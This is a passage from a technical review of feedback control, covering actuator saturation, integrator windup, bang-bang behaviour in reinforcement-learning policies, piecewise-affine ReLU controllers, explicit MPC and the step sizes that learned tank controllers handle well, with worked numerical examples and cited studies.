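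Kapasouris, Athans and Stein (1988) dealt with this problem in *Design of Feedback Control Systems for Unstable Plants with Saturating Actuators* by filtering the setpoint before it reached the controller. The loop still responded linearly to small setpoint changes, as designed, and the filter acted on changes large enough to cause saturation. Such a filter can't prevent saturation caused by a large outside load.

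Fusion researchers face the same difficulty in tokamaks, machines that hold a ring of hot plasma in a magnetic field. Stretching the plasma vertically improves performance but makes it unstable, so it drifts up or down unless coils push it back. *A tutorial on inversion-based shape control with design application to NSTX-U* (2026) therefore rates controllers by the largest sudden vertical shift from which they can recover. According to the tutorial, loss of control is expected if that shift is about 2% of the plasma's minor radius (half the thickness of the ring), while more than 5% is safe and more than 10% is robust.

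In *On the feasibility of model-based feedback control of vertical instability growth rate*, Kumar, Clauser and colleagues (2026) simulated such a loop for a planned power plant. A neural network predicts how fast the instability will grow, and an optimiser uses the prediction to choose coil voltages of up to 500 V. They disturbed the loop with sudden rises in internal inductance, a measure of how strongly the current is concentrated in the plasma's centre. After a rise of 0.10, the voltage peaked at 320 V and the loop recovered in 0.4 seconds. A rise of 0.25 would require 800 V if the voltage scaled in proportion. In the simulation, the voltage reached its 500 V limit immediately and the loop lost control.

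The larger disturbance may also have taken the plasma outside the network's training data, so the voltage limit may not be the only cause. Another test by Kumar and colleagues is easier to interpret. Starting from the same plasma, they reduced the limit from 500 V to 200 V, and the time to reach the target rose from 0.5 to 1.4 seconds. With a still lower limit, the controller failed.

### Recovery depends on the time spent at the limit

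Output limits also cause integrator windup in controllers that add up the error over time. While the actuator is at its limit, the error persists and the running total keeps growing, although a larger total can't produce any more action. When the error changes sign, the actuator stays at its limit until the total has fallen enough.

Suppose a controller's output is 0.1 times the accumulated error, with a limit of 1, and an engineer tests it without a plant by feeding it a constant error of 2. The computed output reaches the limit of 1 after 5 seconds, 2 after 10 seconds and 4 after 20. If the error then steps to −1, the computed output falls by 0.1 per second. The actual output therefore stays at its limit for another 10 seconds if the step comes after 10 seconds, and for another 30 if it comes after 20. The step and the actual output just before it are the same in both tests, so the engineer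 cannot predict the difference from them alone.

Åström and Murray simulate the same effect in a car with cruise control. At 5 seconds the car meets a hill so steep that even full throttle barely restores its speed. The car returns to the setpoint at 25 seconds, but by then the running total is so large that the throttle stays fully open. The car overshoots and doesn't settle until 40 seconds. On a gentler hill, the throttle would never reach its limit and there would be no windup. For robot arms, *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control* (2026) describes windup as routine because large setpoint steps are common.

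The standard remedies are called anti-windup methods. In back-calculation, the controller subtracts the action it computed from the action the actuator can deliver, multiplies the difference by a gain and feeds the result back into the integrator. The difference is zero in normal operation. At the limit, this feedback keeps the computed output close to the actual one, so the action changes as soon as the error changes sign. Åström and Murray advise against making the gain too large, because measurement noise could then reset the integrator. An IEEE overview also describes conditional integration, which stops the integrator during saturation. Anti-windup methods prevent overshoot, but according to the University of Illinois, they can't remove the delay caused by the actuator's limits.

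Learned controllers can use the same remedies if their designers build them in. *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places a limit and an anti-windup filter inside a speed controller. The controller's feedback is ordinary proportional-integral feedback within the limit. When a network receives the running total as an input, the designer can also bound the total itself, as Zhang, Mattsson and Wigren did for their tank.

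### Why reinforcement learning drives actions to their limits

The output of a well-tuned PID loop typically reaches its limits only after large disturbances. Networks trained by reinforcement learning often learn to switch between the two limits, a behavior called bang-bang control. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) explains this behavior with Pontryagin's maximum principle, a classical theorem of optimal control.

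They consider a plant in which the action a has a linear effect on the rate of change, and a reward equal to some function of the plant's state minus a cost c(a) for acting. Let b be the benefit of acting, meaning how much one more unit of action now would add to future reward. According to the theorem, the best action at each moment is the value of a between −1 and 1 that maximises

b·a − c(a).

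If there is no penalty for acting, this expression is a straight line in a, so it is highest at one end. The best action is 1 whenever b is positive and −1 whenever it is negative, however small b is. If the penalty is the size of a, as with fuel, the expression is two straight pieces that meet at a = 0. The best action is zero when b is between −1 and 1, and full action otherwise. If the penalty is a², as with energy, the expression is a curve with its peak at a = b/2, so the best action is proportional to b until it reaches the limit.

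| Cost of acting | b = 0.2 | b = 0.8 | b = 1.5 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Size of a (fuel) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a² (energy) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 1 |

The theorem does not determine the action when b is exactly zero or, with the fuel cost, exactly 1 or −1. This exception matters in process control. Spielberg and colleagues used a reward equal to the negative of the distance from the setpoint, with no penalty for acting. In a simple tank with such a reward, the best plan is to run the pump at full power until the level reaches the setpoint, and then to supply just enough to hold it there. A larger upward setpoint step therefore gets the same initial action for a longer time, so amplitude scaling fails even though the controller is optimal for its reward.

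The argument is about an ideal controller in continuous time, but digital controllers act at intervals, and training may not find the ideal one. Seyde and colleagues therefore tested how closely trained networks approach bang-bang control. They used four learning algorithms (PPO, SAC, MPO and DreamerV2) on simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, such as swinging up a pole on a cart or making a four-legged robot run. These algorithms normally draw each action from a bell curve whose centre and width the network sets. The researchers replaced the curve with a weighted coin toss between the two extreme actions for each motor.

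The restricted controllers generally did as well as the normal ones. On the cart-and-pole task that penalizes actions, however, the restricted controller balanced the pole but kept incurring penalties for large actions because it couldn't make small ones. The restriction also hurt SAC on the cart-and-pole tasks and DreamerV2 on a task in which a robot finger spins an object.

The researchers then counted how often the normal MPO controllers chose each size of action, using 11 bins and 1,000 time steps. Many actions were in the outermost bins, especially in the finger task and two of the walking tasks. In the cart and pole task, the actions were extreme during the swing-up and close to zero during balancing. The researchers also trained restricted controllers to imitate the normal ones. The imitators did well on every task except humanoid walking, so the intermediate actions were mostly unnecessary.

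Penalizing large or abrupt actions made them smaller and smoother, but the four-legged robot scored lower on its original reward, and its gait was only slightly more robust to disturbances. In tasks where rewards were rare, normal controllers with a penalty learned to do almost nothing, because standing still avoided the penalty and they never found the reward. A designer who wants proportional responses therefore can't simply add a large penalty.

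### More recent measurements

Later work confirms that trained controllers often saturate, but the amount varies widely. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring* (2026) reports the share of actions that exceeded 95% of the limit on nine simulated robot tasks, for two training methods. In a maze task with a humanoid robot, the share was 0.7% with one method and 92.3% with the other. Since the task was the same, the maximum principle alone can't explain the difference, and the training method must also matter a great deal.

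A high share of extreme actions also does not mean that the controller has found the best solution. Shamass trained SAC controllers to bring a frictionless cart to rest near a target as quickly as possible. The best solution is full thrust in one direction, then full thrust in the other. The trained controllers took 31.6 steps on average, against 30.3 for a nearly ideal reference, although only 32% of their actions exceeded 90% of the limit. Shamass then changed the training to compensate for the weak signal near the limits of tanh. The share of extreme actions rose to 99%, but the cart reached the target in only 2% of trials because the controllers had not learned when to switch direction.

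*Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (2026) builds on the findings of Seyde and colleagues. It starts with a coarse set of extreme actions and adds intermediate ones where the estimated rewards suggest they would help.

Saturation from large weights can also make a controller too sensitive. The rule tanh(20e) gives 0.197 for an error of 0.01 and 0.964 for an error of 0.1, so it stops being proportional to the error at errors a tenth as large as for tanh(2e). *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) found that saturated flight controllers reacted aggressively to small errors and caused oscillations. When training included methods meant to smooth the actions, the inputs to tanh stayed within 0.6 of zero in one part of the controller and within 0.4 in another. In those ranges tanh falls short of a straight line by at most 11%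 and 5% respectively, so the output layer is close to linear. Some oscillation also occurred without saturation.

### Ordinary loops saturate too

These effects may not be specific to neural networks, since a PID controller's actuator also has limits, and a network may even handle them better. In *Robust PIDNet Control of a Dual-Actuator Thrust Vectoring Platform* (2026), a PID controller was at its limits for 14.5% of a run, mostly during sudden changes and reversals, and its stability analysis didn't apply during that time. The competing network's tanh output kept every action within the limits. Its stability analysis included the tanh, so the analysis remained valid throughout.

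The objection is right about the output. Whether the limit is a clipping rule or a tanh layer, engineers know where it is and can choose step sizes that stay clear of it. Hidden units are a different matter. Consider a network with two hidden tanh units and no limit on its output:

u = tanh(4e) + tanh(4e − 8) + 1.

The output is almost zero at zero error and rises to 0.96 at an error of 0.5. It then rises only to 1.04 at an error of 1.5, because one unit has levelled off at 1 and the other is still close to −1. At an error of 2, the second unit is in the steep part of its curve and the output is 2. The local gain is 4 at zero error, about 0.01 at an error of 1, and 4 again at an error of 2.

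If this controller drives a valve that accepts values up to 5, the valve is never near its limit. An engineer who tested steps of 0.5 and 1.5 would see almost the same action for both and might blame a stuck valve. Anti-windup wouldn't help either, because back-calculation relies on a difference between the computed action and the one the actuator delivers, which is zero here.

The engineer can still record the output of every hidden unit during a test and see which ones have saturated. With two units, these records explain the flat stretch at once. With hundreds, they are harder to interpret, because some units can saturate without much effect on the action as long as others still respond. The weights determine the errors at which the gain will drop, but no single weight marks them the way a PID controller's limit does.

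## How a ReLU controller changes its gain from region to region

If the hidden units are ReLUs, an engineer can calculate exactly where the gain will change and by how much. A ReLU doesn't level off gradually as a tanh unit does, so the controller's gain stays constant until a change in the input switches a unit on or off, and then jumps to a new value.

### One affine rule per region

A unit is active if its total is positive and inactive otherwise. An input's activation pattern is the list of which units are active and which are inactive for that input. Inactive units output zero and active units output their total unchanged, so the network computes a single affine function as long as the pattern stays the same.

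Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, work through a network with two inputs and three hidden units. The totals of the hidden units are

z₁ = −2.7x₁ − 0.8x₂ − 0.4,

z₂ = 0.2x₁ + 2.0x₂ + 0.6,

z₃ = 1.0x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 1.2,

and the output is u = −2.0·ReLU(z₁) − 2.4·ReLU(z₂) + 1.2·ReLU(z₃) + 1.4. For the input (0.5, −0.5) the totals are −1.35, −0.30 and 1.75, so only the third unit is active. Deleting the other two leaves

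u = 1.2·(1.0x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 1.2) + 1.4 = 1.2x₁ − 0.12x₂ + 2.84,

which gives 3.5, the same as the full network. The formula holds for every other input with this activation pattern too. On all of them the local gain is 1.2 for the first input and −0.12 for the second.

The inputs that share a pattern form an affine region. Each unit's condition for being active or inactive is a linear inequality, so the region has flat sides. With one input it is an interval, and with two it is a polygon. In a deeper network the deletion works layer by layer. On region r, a network with L hidden layers computes

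f(x) = W_r·x + b_r, with W_r = W_r⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ · W_r⁽ᴸ⁾ · … · W_r⁽¹⁾.

Here W_r⁽ᵏ⁾ is the weight matrix of layer k with zeros in every column that multiplies an inactive unit. The matrix W_r contains the local gains, and b_r is the combined contribution of the biases.

### A controller with three gains

Three hidden units are enough to produce very different responses to different steps. Consider the controller

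f(e) = 0.5·ReLU(e) − 0.2·ReLU(−e) + 2·ReLU(e − 1),

where e is the error.

| Error | Active units | Action | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Second | 0.2e | 0.2 |
| 0 to 1 | First | 0.5e | 0.5 |
| Above 1 | First and third | 2.5e − 2 | 2.5 |

Suppose this controller runs a pump that can fill and drain a tank, and one unit of action moves the level by one unit before the next measurement. The next error is then e − f(e).

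| Starting error | Next error | Second | Third | Measurements until within 5% of the starting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 5 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.8 | −0.64 | 12 |
| 4 | −4 | −3.2 | −2.56 | 15 |
| −2 | −1.6 | −1.28 | −1.02 | 14 |

An error of 0.5 halves at every measurement, without overshoot. An error of 2 produces an action of 3, so the level passes the setpoint by 1, an overshoot of 50%. An error of 4 produces an action of 8 and an overshoot of 100%. An error of −2 doesn't overshoot, but it shrinks by only 20% at each measurement. An engineer who tested steps of 0.1 and 0.5 would find that the response scales exactly with step size, and might expect the error after a step of 4 to halve at every measurement too.

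A linear controller with a gain of 2.5 would make this loop unstable, because the error would change by a factor of −1.5 at each measurement. With the ReLU controller, the loop recovers from any starting error. A large positive error overshoots once to a negative value, and the gain of 0.2 then slowly brings it back to zero. So the local gain at a single operating point doesn't determine whether the whole loop is stable.

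The action is continuous at an error of 1, even though the gain jumps there. The action is 0.5e just below 1 and 2.5e − 2 just above, and the constant −2 makes both expressions equal 0.5 at the boundary. If a controller instead multiplied the error by 0.5 below 1 and by 2.5 above, its action would jump from 0.5 to 2.5, and a noisy error near 1 would make the pump switch back and forth. A ReLU network can't have such a jump, because ReLU is continuous and so is any combination of ReLUs.

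A very steep piece can still look like a jump. Orfanos and Lelis trained a network with a single hidden unit to drive a car out of a valley by rocking back and forth. The network's gain for velocity was so large that it nearly always applied full acceleration, on a scale from −1 to 1. They replaced the network with a rule that accelerates fully to the left when the car is moving left, and fully to the right otherwise. The rule scored 92.2 and the network 92.8, where 90 counts as solving the task.

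With several inputs, continuity also restricts how the gain can change. The rules on the two sides of a boundary agree everywhere along it, so a small step parallel to the boundary gets the same response on both sides. If the three-unit controller receives the setpoint and the level separately and computes the error from them, its boundary lies where the setpoint is 1 above the level. Raising both by the same amount moves the input parallel to that boundary and leaves the action unchanged, whichever side the input is on. The two sides respond differently only to steps that change the error.

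### Finding every breakpoint along a line

One can read the breakpoints of the three-unit controller from its formula, but not those of a network with several layers. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an exact procedure for finding such a network's breakpoints along any straight line of inputs. For a step, the line is x₀ + t·d, where x₀ is the operating point, d is the direction of the step and t is its size.

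1. In the first layer, each unit's total is a straight-line function of t, so it crosses zero at most once (unless it is zero throughout). Solve for each crossing and sort the crossings by size.
2. Between neighbouring crossings, the outputs of the first layer are straight-line functions of t, and so are the totals in the second layer. Solve for their crossings within each interval and add these to the list.
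3. Repeat for every remaining layer.
4. Run the network at each crossing and at the two ends of the line, and join the resulting actions with straight lines.

For example, let the first layer compute p = ReLU(e) and q = ReLU(e − 2), and let one unit in the second layer compute u = ReLU(p − 2q − 1). For errors from 0 to 5, the first layer has a breakpoint at 2. Below 2, the input to the second layer's ReLU is e − 1, which crosses zero at 1. Above 2, it is e − 2(e − 2) − 1 = 3 − e, which crosses zero at 3. The action is therefore zero up to an error of 1, rises to 1 at an error of 2, falls back to zero at 3 and stays there. A step of 2 would produce a response, but steps of 1, 3 and 4 would not. Along a line, a unit in a later layer can switch on and then off again, as this one does, whereas a first-layer unit can switch at most once.

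For a controller without memory, the resulting graph shows the action after a step of any size in the chosen direction, without any experiments. A controller whose only input is the error needs one sweep, while a controller with more inputs needs a separate sweep for each direction. In a closed loop, the plant's response soon moves the measurements off the line covered by the sweep.

In the worst case, the number of segments multiplies with every layer. A layer of 64 units can divide a line into 65 segments, and a second such layer can divide each of these into 65, for a total of 4,225. Sotoudeh and Thakur found far fewer segments in practice, because most units never switch along a given line. Their program often finished within seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

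The researchers applied it to a network for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and varied the distance to an aircraft approaching head-on. Over one stretch, the advice was "weak left" at every distance they sampled, but the exact sweep revealed a band of "strong left" between the samples. They also found an area behind the aircraft where an intruder on the left could cause a weak left turn, towards the intruder. The advice can jump because the system chooses the advisory with the best score, even though the scores are continuous.

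The response to a step is the sum of the changes over the segments it crosses. On each segment the action changes by the gain times the segment's width, so the three-unit controller's response to a step from 0 to 2 is 0.5·1 + 2.5·1 = 3. Sotoudeh and Thakur used the same principle to calculate how much each input contributes to a network's output. On image classifiers, an older method that sampled the gain at evenly spaced points had errors of 25% to 45%. Estimating a controller's step response from local gains measured at a few operating points may be similarly unreliable.

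### How many regions training produces

A controller might need many small regions where it spends most of its time, since more regions allow finer control. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether training produces them. They used the algorithm PPO to train 18 network shapes, with one to four hidden layers and between 32 and 192 hidden units, on four simulated locomotion tasks (HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and Swimmer). They trained each shape on each task five times, from different random seeds.

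To count regions, the researchers recorded the states in an episode, joined successive states with straight lines, and searched each line for breakpoints, where it crossed into another region. They counted each crossing as a transition, even if the controller had visited that region before. They then divided the number of transitions by the number of hidden units and by the path length to get a density they could compare between networks.

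They measured this density along two sorts of path. The first was a fixed trajectory from the fully trained controller, which they also used to test earlier versions of the network. The number of transitions along it rose by only about 50% during training. The second was the trajectory that each version of the controller produced itself. The number of transitions rose along these trajectories too, but the trajectories got longer and the density fell. By the end of training, the density along the controller's own trajectories was in the same range as along trajectories of random actions, so training had not concentrated the regions around the states the controller visited.

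The number of regions depended mainly on the number of units, and only slightly on how many layers they were split across. Cohan and colleagues found roughly one transition per unit along random lines through the origin, throughout training. A network with two layers of 64 units would therefore have about 128 transitions along such a line, far below the maximum of 4,224.

Results varied more in further experiments. On a lunar landing task, density along the fixed trajectory rose as before, but density along the current trajectories did not fall. With another algorithm, SAC, density started high, dropped quickly and then rose again. Networks that learned by copying a trained controller's actions showed no general increase and had lower densities. Cohan and colleagues suggest that different starting weights or a different order of training data could explain this, but their experiments don't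 separate the two. They also didn't test process control, where a controller may stay close to one operating point for hours and then receive a large step.

### What a count of regions leaves out

Two controllers can have the same number of regions and respond very differently. If we change the three-unit controller to

0.5·ReLU(e) − 0.49·ReLU(−e) + 0.02·ReLU(e − 1),

it still has three regions with the same boundaries, but its gains are now 0.49, 0.5 and 0.52. A step of 2 produces an action of 1.02 instead of 3, within 2% of what a linear controller of gain 0.5 would give. To predict step responses, an engineer needs the change in gain at each boundary as well as the number of boundaries.

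In one simple case, training can remove the change in gain between regions. Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe (2026), in *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR*, studied a linear plant with one state and a quadratic cost, for which the best controller is linear. Their controller adds a bias-free ReLU network to a fixed gain that already stabilises the plant, so it has one gain for positive states and one for negative states. They proved that, with a wide enough network, small enough training steps and suitable random starting weights, both gains very probably converge to the same optimal value, while the number of regions stays at two. The proof assumes exact knowledge of the plant and starting states on both sides of zero, so ordinary training may do worse.

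In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 12 hidden units to reproduce x² between −3 and 3, where the true slope runs from −6 to 6. They counted only breakpoints at which the slope changed by more than 0.05. When they increased the number of training points from 5 to 150, the count rose only from 10 to 12, but the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from better-placed breakpoints and better slopes between them. These networks learned from correct answers and had a single input, but the result is consistent with the modest growth that Cohan and colleagues observed.

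Training can adjust the gain within a region without creating new regions. *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) points out that as long as the activation pattern stays fixed, minimising the squared error is the same as fitting the local gains by linear regression. The amount of data a region needs then depends on the number of gains in that region rather than the number of weights in the network.

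Orfanos and Lelis translated whole controllers into if-then-else programs with one affine rule per activation pattern. A network with 32 hidden units has more than 4 billion conceivable patterns. Over 100 episodes, their trained networks used from about 200 patterns on a swimming task to about 5,000 on a walking task. They also trained networks with six units, which can have at most 64 patterns. On a hopping task, the small networks scored 3,715 and the large ones 3,749. On HalfCheetah, the small networks scored 7,741 and the large ones 11,428. Some tasks therefore seem to need many more gains than others. An engineer can read the gains on both sides of any boundary from the program, although thousands of rules are too many to check by hand.

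### Piecewise-affine control by design

Model predictive control (MPC), a standard method in the chemical industry, also produces changes of gain, so they are not a defect peculiar to neural networks. At each measurement, an MPC controller uses a model of the plant to plan a sequence of future actions that minimises a cost function while respecting limits on levels, temperatures or valves. It carries out only the first action, then plans again at the next measurement.

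A tank that must not overflow shows why this leads to several gains. Suppose the level is x above its setpoint, and the controller can drain an amount u before the next measurement. It minimises (x − u)² + u², a compromise between the remaining deviation and the effort, but the next level must be at most 1 above the setpoint. Without the limit, the best action is x/2. The limit requires u to be at least x − 1, which is more than x/2 when x is above 2. The best rule is therefore

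u = max(x/2, x − 1),

with a gain of 0.5 up to a deviation of 2 and a gain of 1 beyond it. A step of 1 produces an action of 0.5, a step of 3 produces 2, and a step of −3 produces −1.5. The controller fails tests of both amplitude scaling and sign symmetry, because only high levels can cause an overflow.

A similar argument applies to practical MPC, which plans many steps ahead with many limits. If the model is linear and the cost is quadratic, then once we know which limits the best plan touches, we can find the plan just by solving linear equations, and the solution is affine in the current state. The set of limits that the plan touches therefore plays the same role as a network's activation pattern. *Explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming* (Bemporad et al., 2000) showed that the complete control law is piecewise linear and continuous, and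 *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (2002) is the journal version of the result. An engineer can thus calculate all the regions and gains in advance and store them in a table, which is called explicit MPC.

A ReLU network can reproduce such a table exactly. Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, prove this by writing each action as the difference of two convex piecewise-affine functions, meaning functions whose graphs only bend upwards. A convex function of this type is the maximum of its affine pieces, and ReLU units can compute a maximum because

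max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

For the tank, this gives u = x/2 + ReLU(x/2 − 1). In general, the proof requires two networks for each action, each with one layer for every affine piece of the function it computes. A network can also take far less memory than a table. The number of regions in the table can grow exponentially with the length of the plan and the number of limits. The number of regions a network can represent also grows exponentially with its number of layers, but the memory it requires grows only linearly.

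The proof shows that the right weights exist, but training may not find them. Turan and Jäschke (2024) warn in *Closed-loop training of static output feedback neural network controllers for large systems* that a network can imitate MPC well on its training data and still control the plant badly. They therefore trained their network in closed loop, on how well it controlled a simulated distillation column. The column has 50 states, too many for a table of regions.

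Conversely, Vega, Balaji and colleagues (2026) show in *End-to-end QP-based policies* that the output of every ReLU controller with one hidden layer is the solution of a quadratic program, the type of problem that MPC solves. This follows because ReLU(z) is the non-negative number closest to z, so each hidden unit's output is the solution of a small optimisation problem. They trained a controller in this form to swing up a pole on a cart and balance it. But the quadratic program contains no model of the cart and no physical limits, so the network does not gain the stability guarantees of a well-designed MPC controller.

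Gain scheduling is an older and simpler way to change the gain. The engineer divides the operating range into parts and chooses a gain for each. A pH controller, for example, might use a low gain near neutral, where the titration curve is steep, and a higher gain further away. Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026), in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, built something similar into a network that makes simulated humanoids imitate recorded motions. The network receives only the pose the humanoid should have at that moment and outputs a matrix of gains and a constant. The action is the gain matrix times the humanoid's actual state, plus the constant and the recorded joint angles.

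At any moment in the motion, this controller responds twice as strongly to a deviation twice as large. Xie and colleagues also penalised large gains during training, because oversensitive controllers make the joints shake. On tasks that included a backflip and parkour, the controller did about as well as an ordinary network and sometimes better. For these tasks, the gain apparently did not need to depend on the humanoid's state.

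The important difference between these methods and an ordinary ReLU network is that every region in these methods has an explanation. In a gain schedule, the engineer has chosen the regions. In explicit MPC, each boundary marks a change in which limits affect the plan. If the tank's limit moves from 1 to 1.5 above the setpoint, the breakpoint moves from 2 to 3, and the engineer can predict this before changing anything. A large MPC table may have too many regions for anyone to read, but each still has an explanation like this. In a trained network, a boundary need not correspond to anything in the plant. The engineer can calculate where it is but may find no reason for it, and retraining from a different random seed may move it.

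### Far from the operating range

A ReLU network has a finite number of regions, so an input that keeps moving in one direction eventually enters a last region. From there on, the action is affine in the distance moved. The identity in the section on scaling shows that the slope is the response of the same network, with all biases set to zero, to a step of 1 in that direction. Without its bias, the three-unit controller has a slope of 2.5 for positive errors and 0.2 for negative ones, so it overshoots by almost 150% when the error is very large and positive, and never overshoots when the error is negative.

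This argument doesn't show how far away the last breakpoint is. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that trained networks become nearly affine almost immediately outside the range of their training data. When they fitted straight lines to the outputs along rays outside that range, the R² was always above 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit). They also proved that the slope approaches a constant at a rate proportional to one over the distance. The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer, in the idealised limit of infinite width and infinitely small training steps, but the experiments covered various widths and depths. The final slope depends on the direction and the training data, so it may differ between opposite directions.

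Rocha and colleagues measured such a difference in a network that learned x² between −3 and 3. Its 64 hidden units used GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU. Although x² is symmetric, the network's slope far from zero was 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At inputs of 200 and −200 it returned about 1,100 and 1,180, while the correct answer is 40,000 for both. One of 15 other networks levelled off completely on the left. A controller with that flaw would respond no more strongly to a very large step down than to a moderately large one. Rocha and colleagues limit these conclusions to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers, because other networks' outputs may approach a constant.

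Extrapolation can succeed if the correct rule is piecewise affine and the training data include all its breakpoints. For example, data with deviations of up to 3 cover both gains of the overflow rule, so a network can learn to continue the higher one. Data that stop at 1.5 cover only the gain of 0.5, which the network will probably continue. At a deviation of 3 it would then drain 1.5 instead of 2, and the level would exceed its limit by 0.5.

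Actuator limits cap the size of the action, but they can't correct its sign. Under the rule ReLU(e) − 1.2·ReLU(e − 3), the action equals the error up to 3, then falls by 0.2 for each further unit of error. At an error of 4 the action is 2.8, so a test there would not raise much concern. The action reaches zero at an error of 18, and beyond that the controller drives the plant away from its setpoint.

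## Which step sizes a controller learns to handle

The formula of a ReLU network shows where its gain changes, but the numbers in the formula come from training. An algorithm adjusts only the weights that affected the actions during training. Take the three-unit controller from the previous section,

f(e) = 0.5·ReLU(e) − 0.2·ReLU(−e) + 2·ReLU(e − 1).

If no error above 1 occurs in training, the third unit always outputs zero. Its output weight then affects no action or reward, so the algorithm leaves that weight at its random starting value. A second network with an output weight of −1 instead of 2 for this unit gives the same action for every error up to 1. At an error of 3, however, the first network's action is 5.5 and the second's is −0.5, which drives the plant away from its setpoint. In larger networks, most units are also active for some small errors, so the response to large errors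 is less arbitrary, but training has not corrected it with data from large errors.

### Why noise rarely produces a large step

Reinforcement learning algorithms discover better actions by varying them, usually with random noise. Control engineers call this exciting the plant, and they distinguish between exciting frequencies and exciting amplitudes. Noise that changes at every sample excites many frequencies, so the data contain information about how quickly the plant reacts. Exciting amplitudes means moving the plant through the whole range of levels at which it will have to work. A linear plant reacts the same way at every level, so noise around one level is enough to learn its behaviour, but learning a nonlinear plant's behaviour requires data from the other levels too.

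*Aiding reinforcement learning for set point control* (Zhang, Mattsson and Wigren, 2023) examines the problem on a double tank. A pump fills an upper tank, which drains through a hole into a lower tank, and the lower tank also drains through a hole. The controller sets the pump voltage between 0 and 10 volts every 2 seconds and has to bring the lower tank's level to a setpoint between 0 and 10 cm.

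With their model's parameters, a constant 1.5 volts holds the lower level at 4.6 cm and a constant 2 volts holds it at 8.1 cm. If the average stays at 1.5 volts and the algorithm adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 volts at every sample, the lower level varies with a standard deviation of only about 0.3 cm, because the tanks are too slow to follow the noise. A sustained change of 0.5 volts moves the level about twelve times as far. Changing the setpoint during training doesn't help at first either, because an untrained network doesn't respond to it systematically.

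The paper's remedy is a simple hand-written controller that runs from the start. It applies 5 volts plus 2 volts for every centimetre the water level is below the setpoint, and the network's output is added to that. The network's last layer starts at zero, so the hand-written rule acts alone when training begins. The researchers deliberately left this rule untuned. According to their model, the water would settle about 1.6 cm too high for a setpoint of 5 cm under the rule alone. But the rule moves the water towards each new setpoint, so the training data covers many levels.

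In simulation, over ten training runs, the unaided network needed 20,000 to 25,000 samples to do as well as the untuned rule. It was helped by random starting water levels in every simulated episode, whereas the real tank continued from whatever level it had reached. After 5,000 samples (almost three hours) on the real tank, the unaided network applied full voltage all the time, and it still failed after 15,000. In the model, about 2.2 volts hold the water at 10 cm, so a pump running near 10 volts keeps the tank full despite the noise, and the data contain almost nothing about how to lower the level. The aided network improved on the hand-written rule and tracked the setpoints better with more training.

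### Many tanks and a harder plant

In their follow-up, *Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning*, Zhang and colleagues made the task harder. Each training episode used a new setpoint and a new simulated tank, with hole sizes and pump strength drawn at random from fixed ranges. The network also received the accumulated error. They trained one version with a hand-written controller and one without, using five random seeds for each.

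The unaided version needed more than 200,000 training steps to match the untuned controller, and after 400,000 it had still not caught up with the aided one. On 500 sampled tanks at five setpoints, the aided version's results varied less from tank to tank, but it overshot more. The researchers attribute the overshoot to the high levels in its training, which favoured a higher gain on the way to the setpoint. On a single tank, across all five seeds, the aided networks tracked every setpoint, while the unaided ones oscillated more and did not track the highest setpoint well.

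The second plant was a simulated tank of wastewater containing ammonia and sodium hydroxide, where the controller added hydrochloric acid to adjust the pH. The unaided network made no progress for the first 100,000 steps. As described in the first section, it also responded slowly at high setpoints. A likely reason is that noise in the acid flow changes the pH least where the plant's gain is low, so the effect of a better action is hardest to detect there. The aided network, which started from an untuned proportional-integral controller, overshot much less than that controller did alone.

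### Small errors and the reward

A controller can train at every level and still handle small errors badly if they barely affect its reward. Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024), in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, trained a simulated car to keep a set distance behind another. With a penalty on the squared error, the trained car settled 0.27 m from the correct distance. The reward divided errors by 15 m, so this one counted as 0.018, or about 0.0003 when squared. The best possible controller for the same reward would have left practically no error, but its total penalty would have been only slightly lower, at 9.12 against 9.24 for the trained network.

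A penalty on the absolute error reduced the offset to 3 mm but caused sharp changes in acceleration. Adding the accumulated error to the squared-error penalty reduced the offset to less than 1 cm and kept the ride smooth. But the trained network doesn't receive the accumulated error as an input, so it can't react to that error in operation. The extra penalty only calibrates the network more precisely to the simulated car.

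The timing of the reward also matters. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*, the reactor study in which a conventional controller supplies the integral action, multiplies each reward by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 during the episode, which favours an accurate final value over a good path to it.

### A learned voltage for every level

As the first section mentioned, a network trained on a single simulated tank made no use of its accumulated error. This is because each level in a fixed tank needs one fixed voltage, according to the tank model. A network that receives the setpoint can learn these voltages as if from a table, and the accumulated error then can't improve the reward. If the pump later wears and delivers a sixth less water per volt, the network may go on applying the voltages it learned.

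| Setpoint (cm) | Learned voltage | Level with the worn pump (cm) | Error (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 1.72 | 4.17 | 1.83 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 6.25 | 2.75 |

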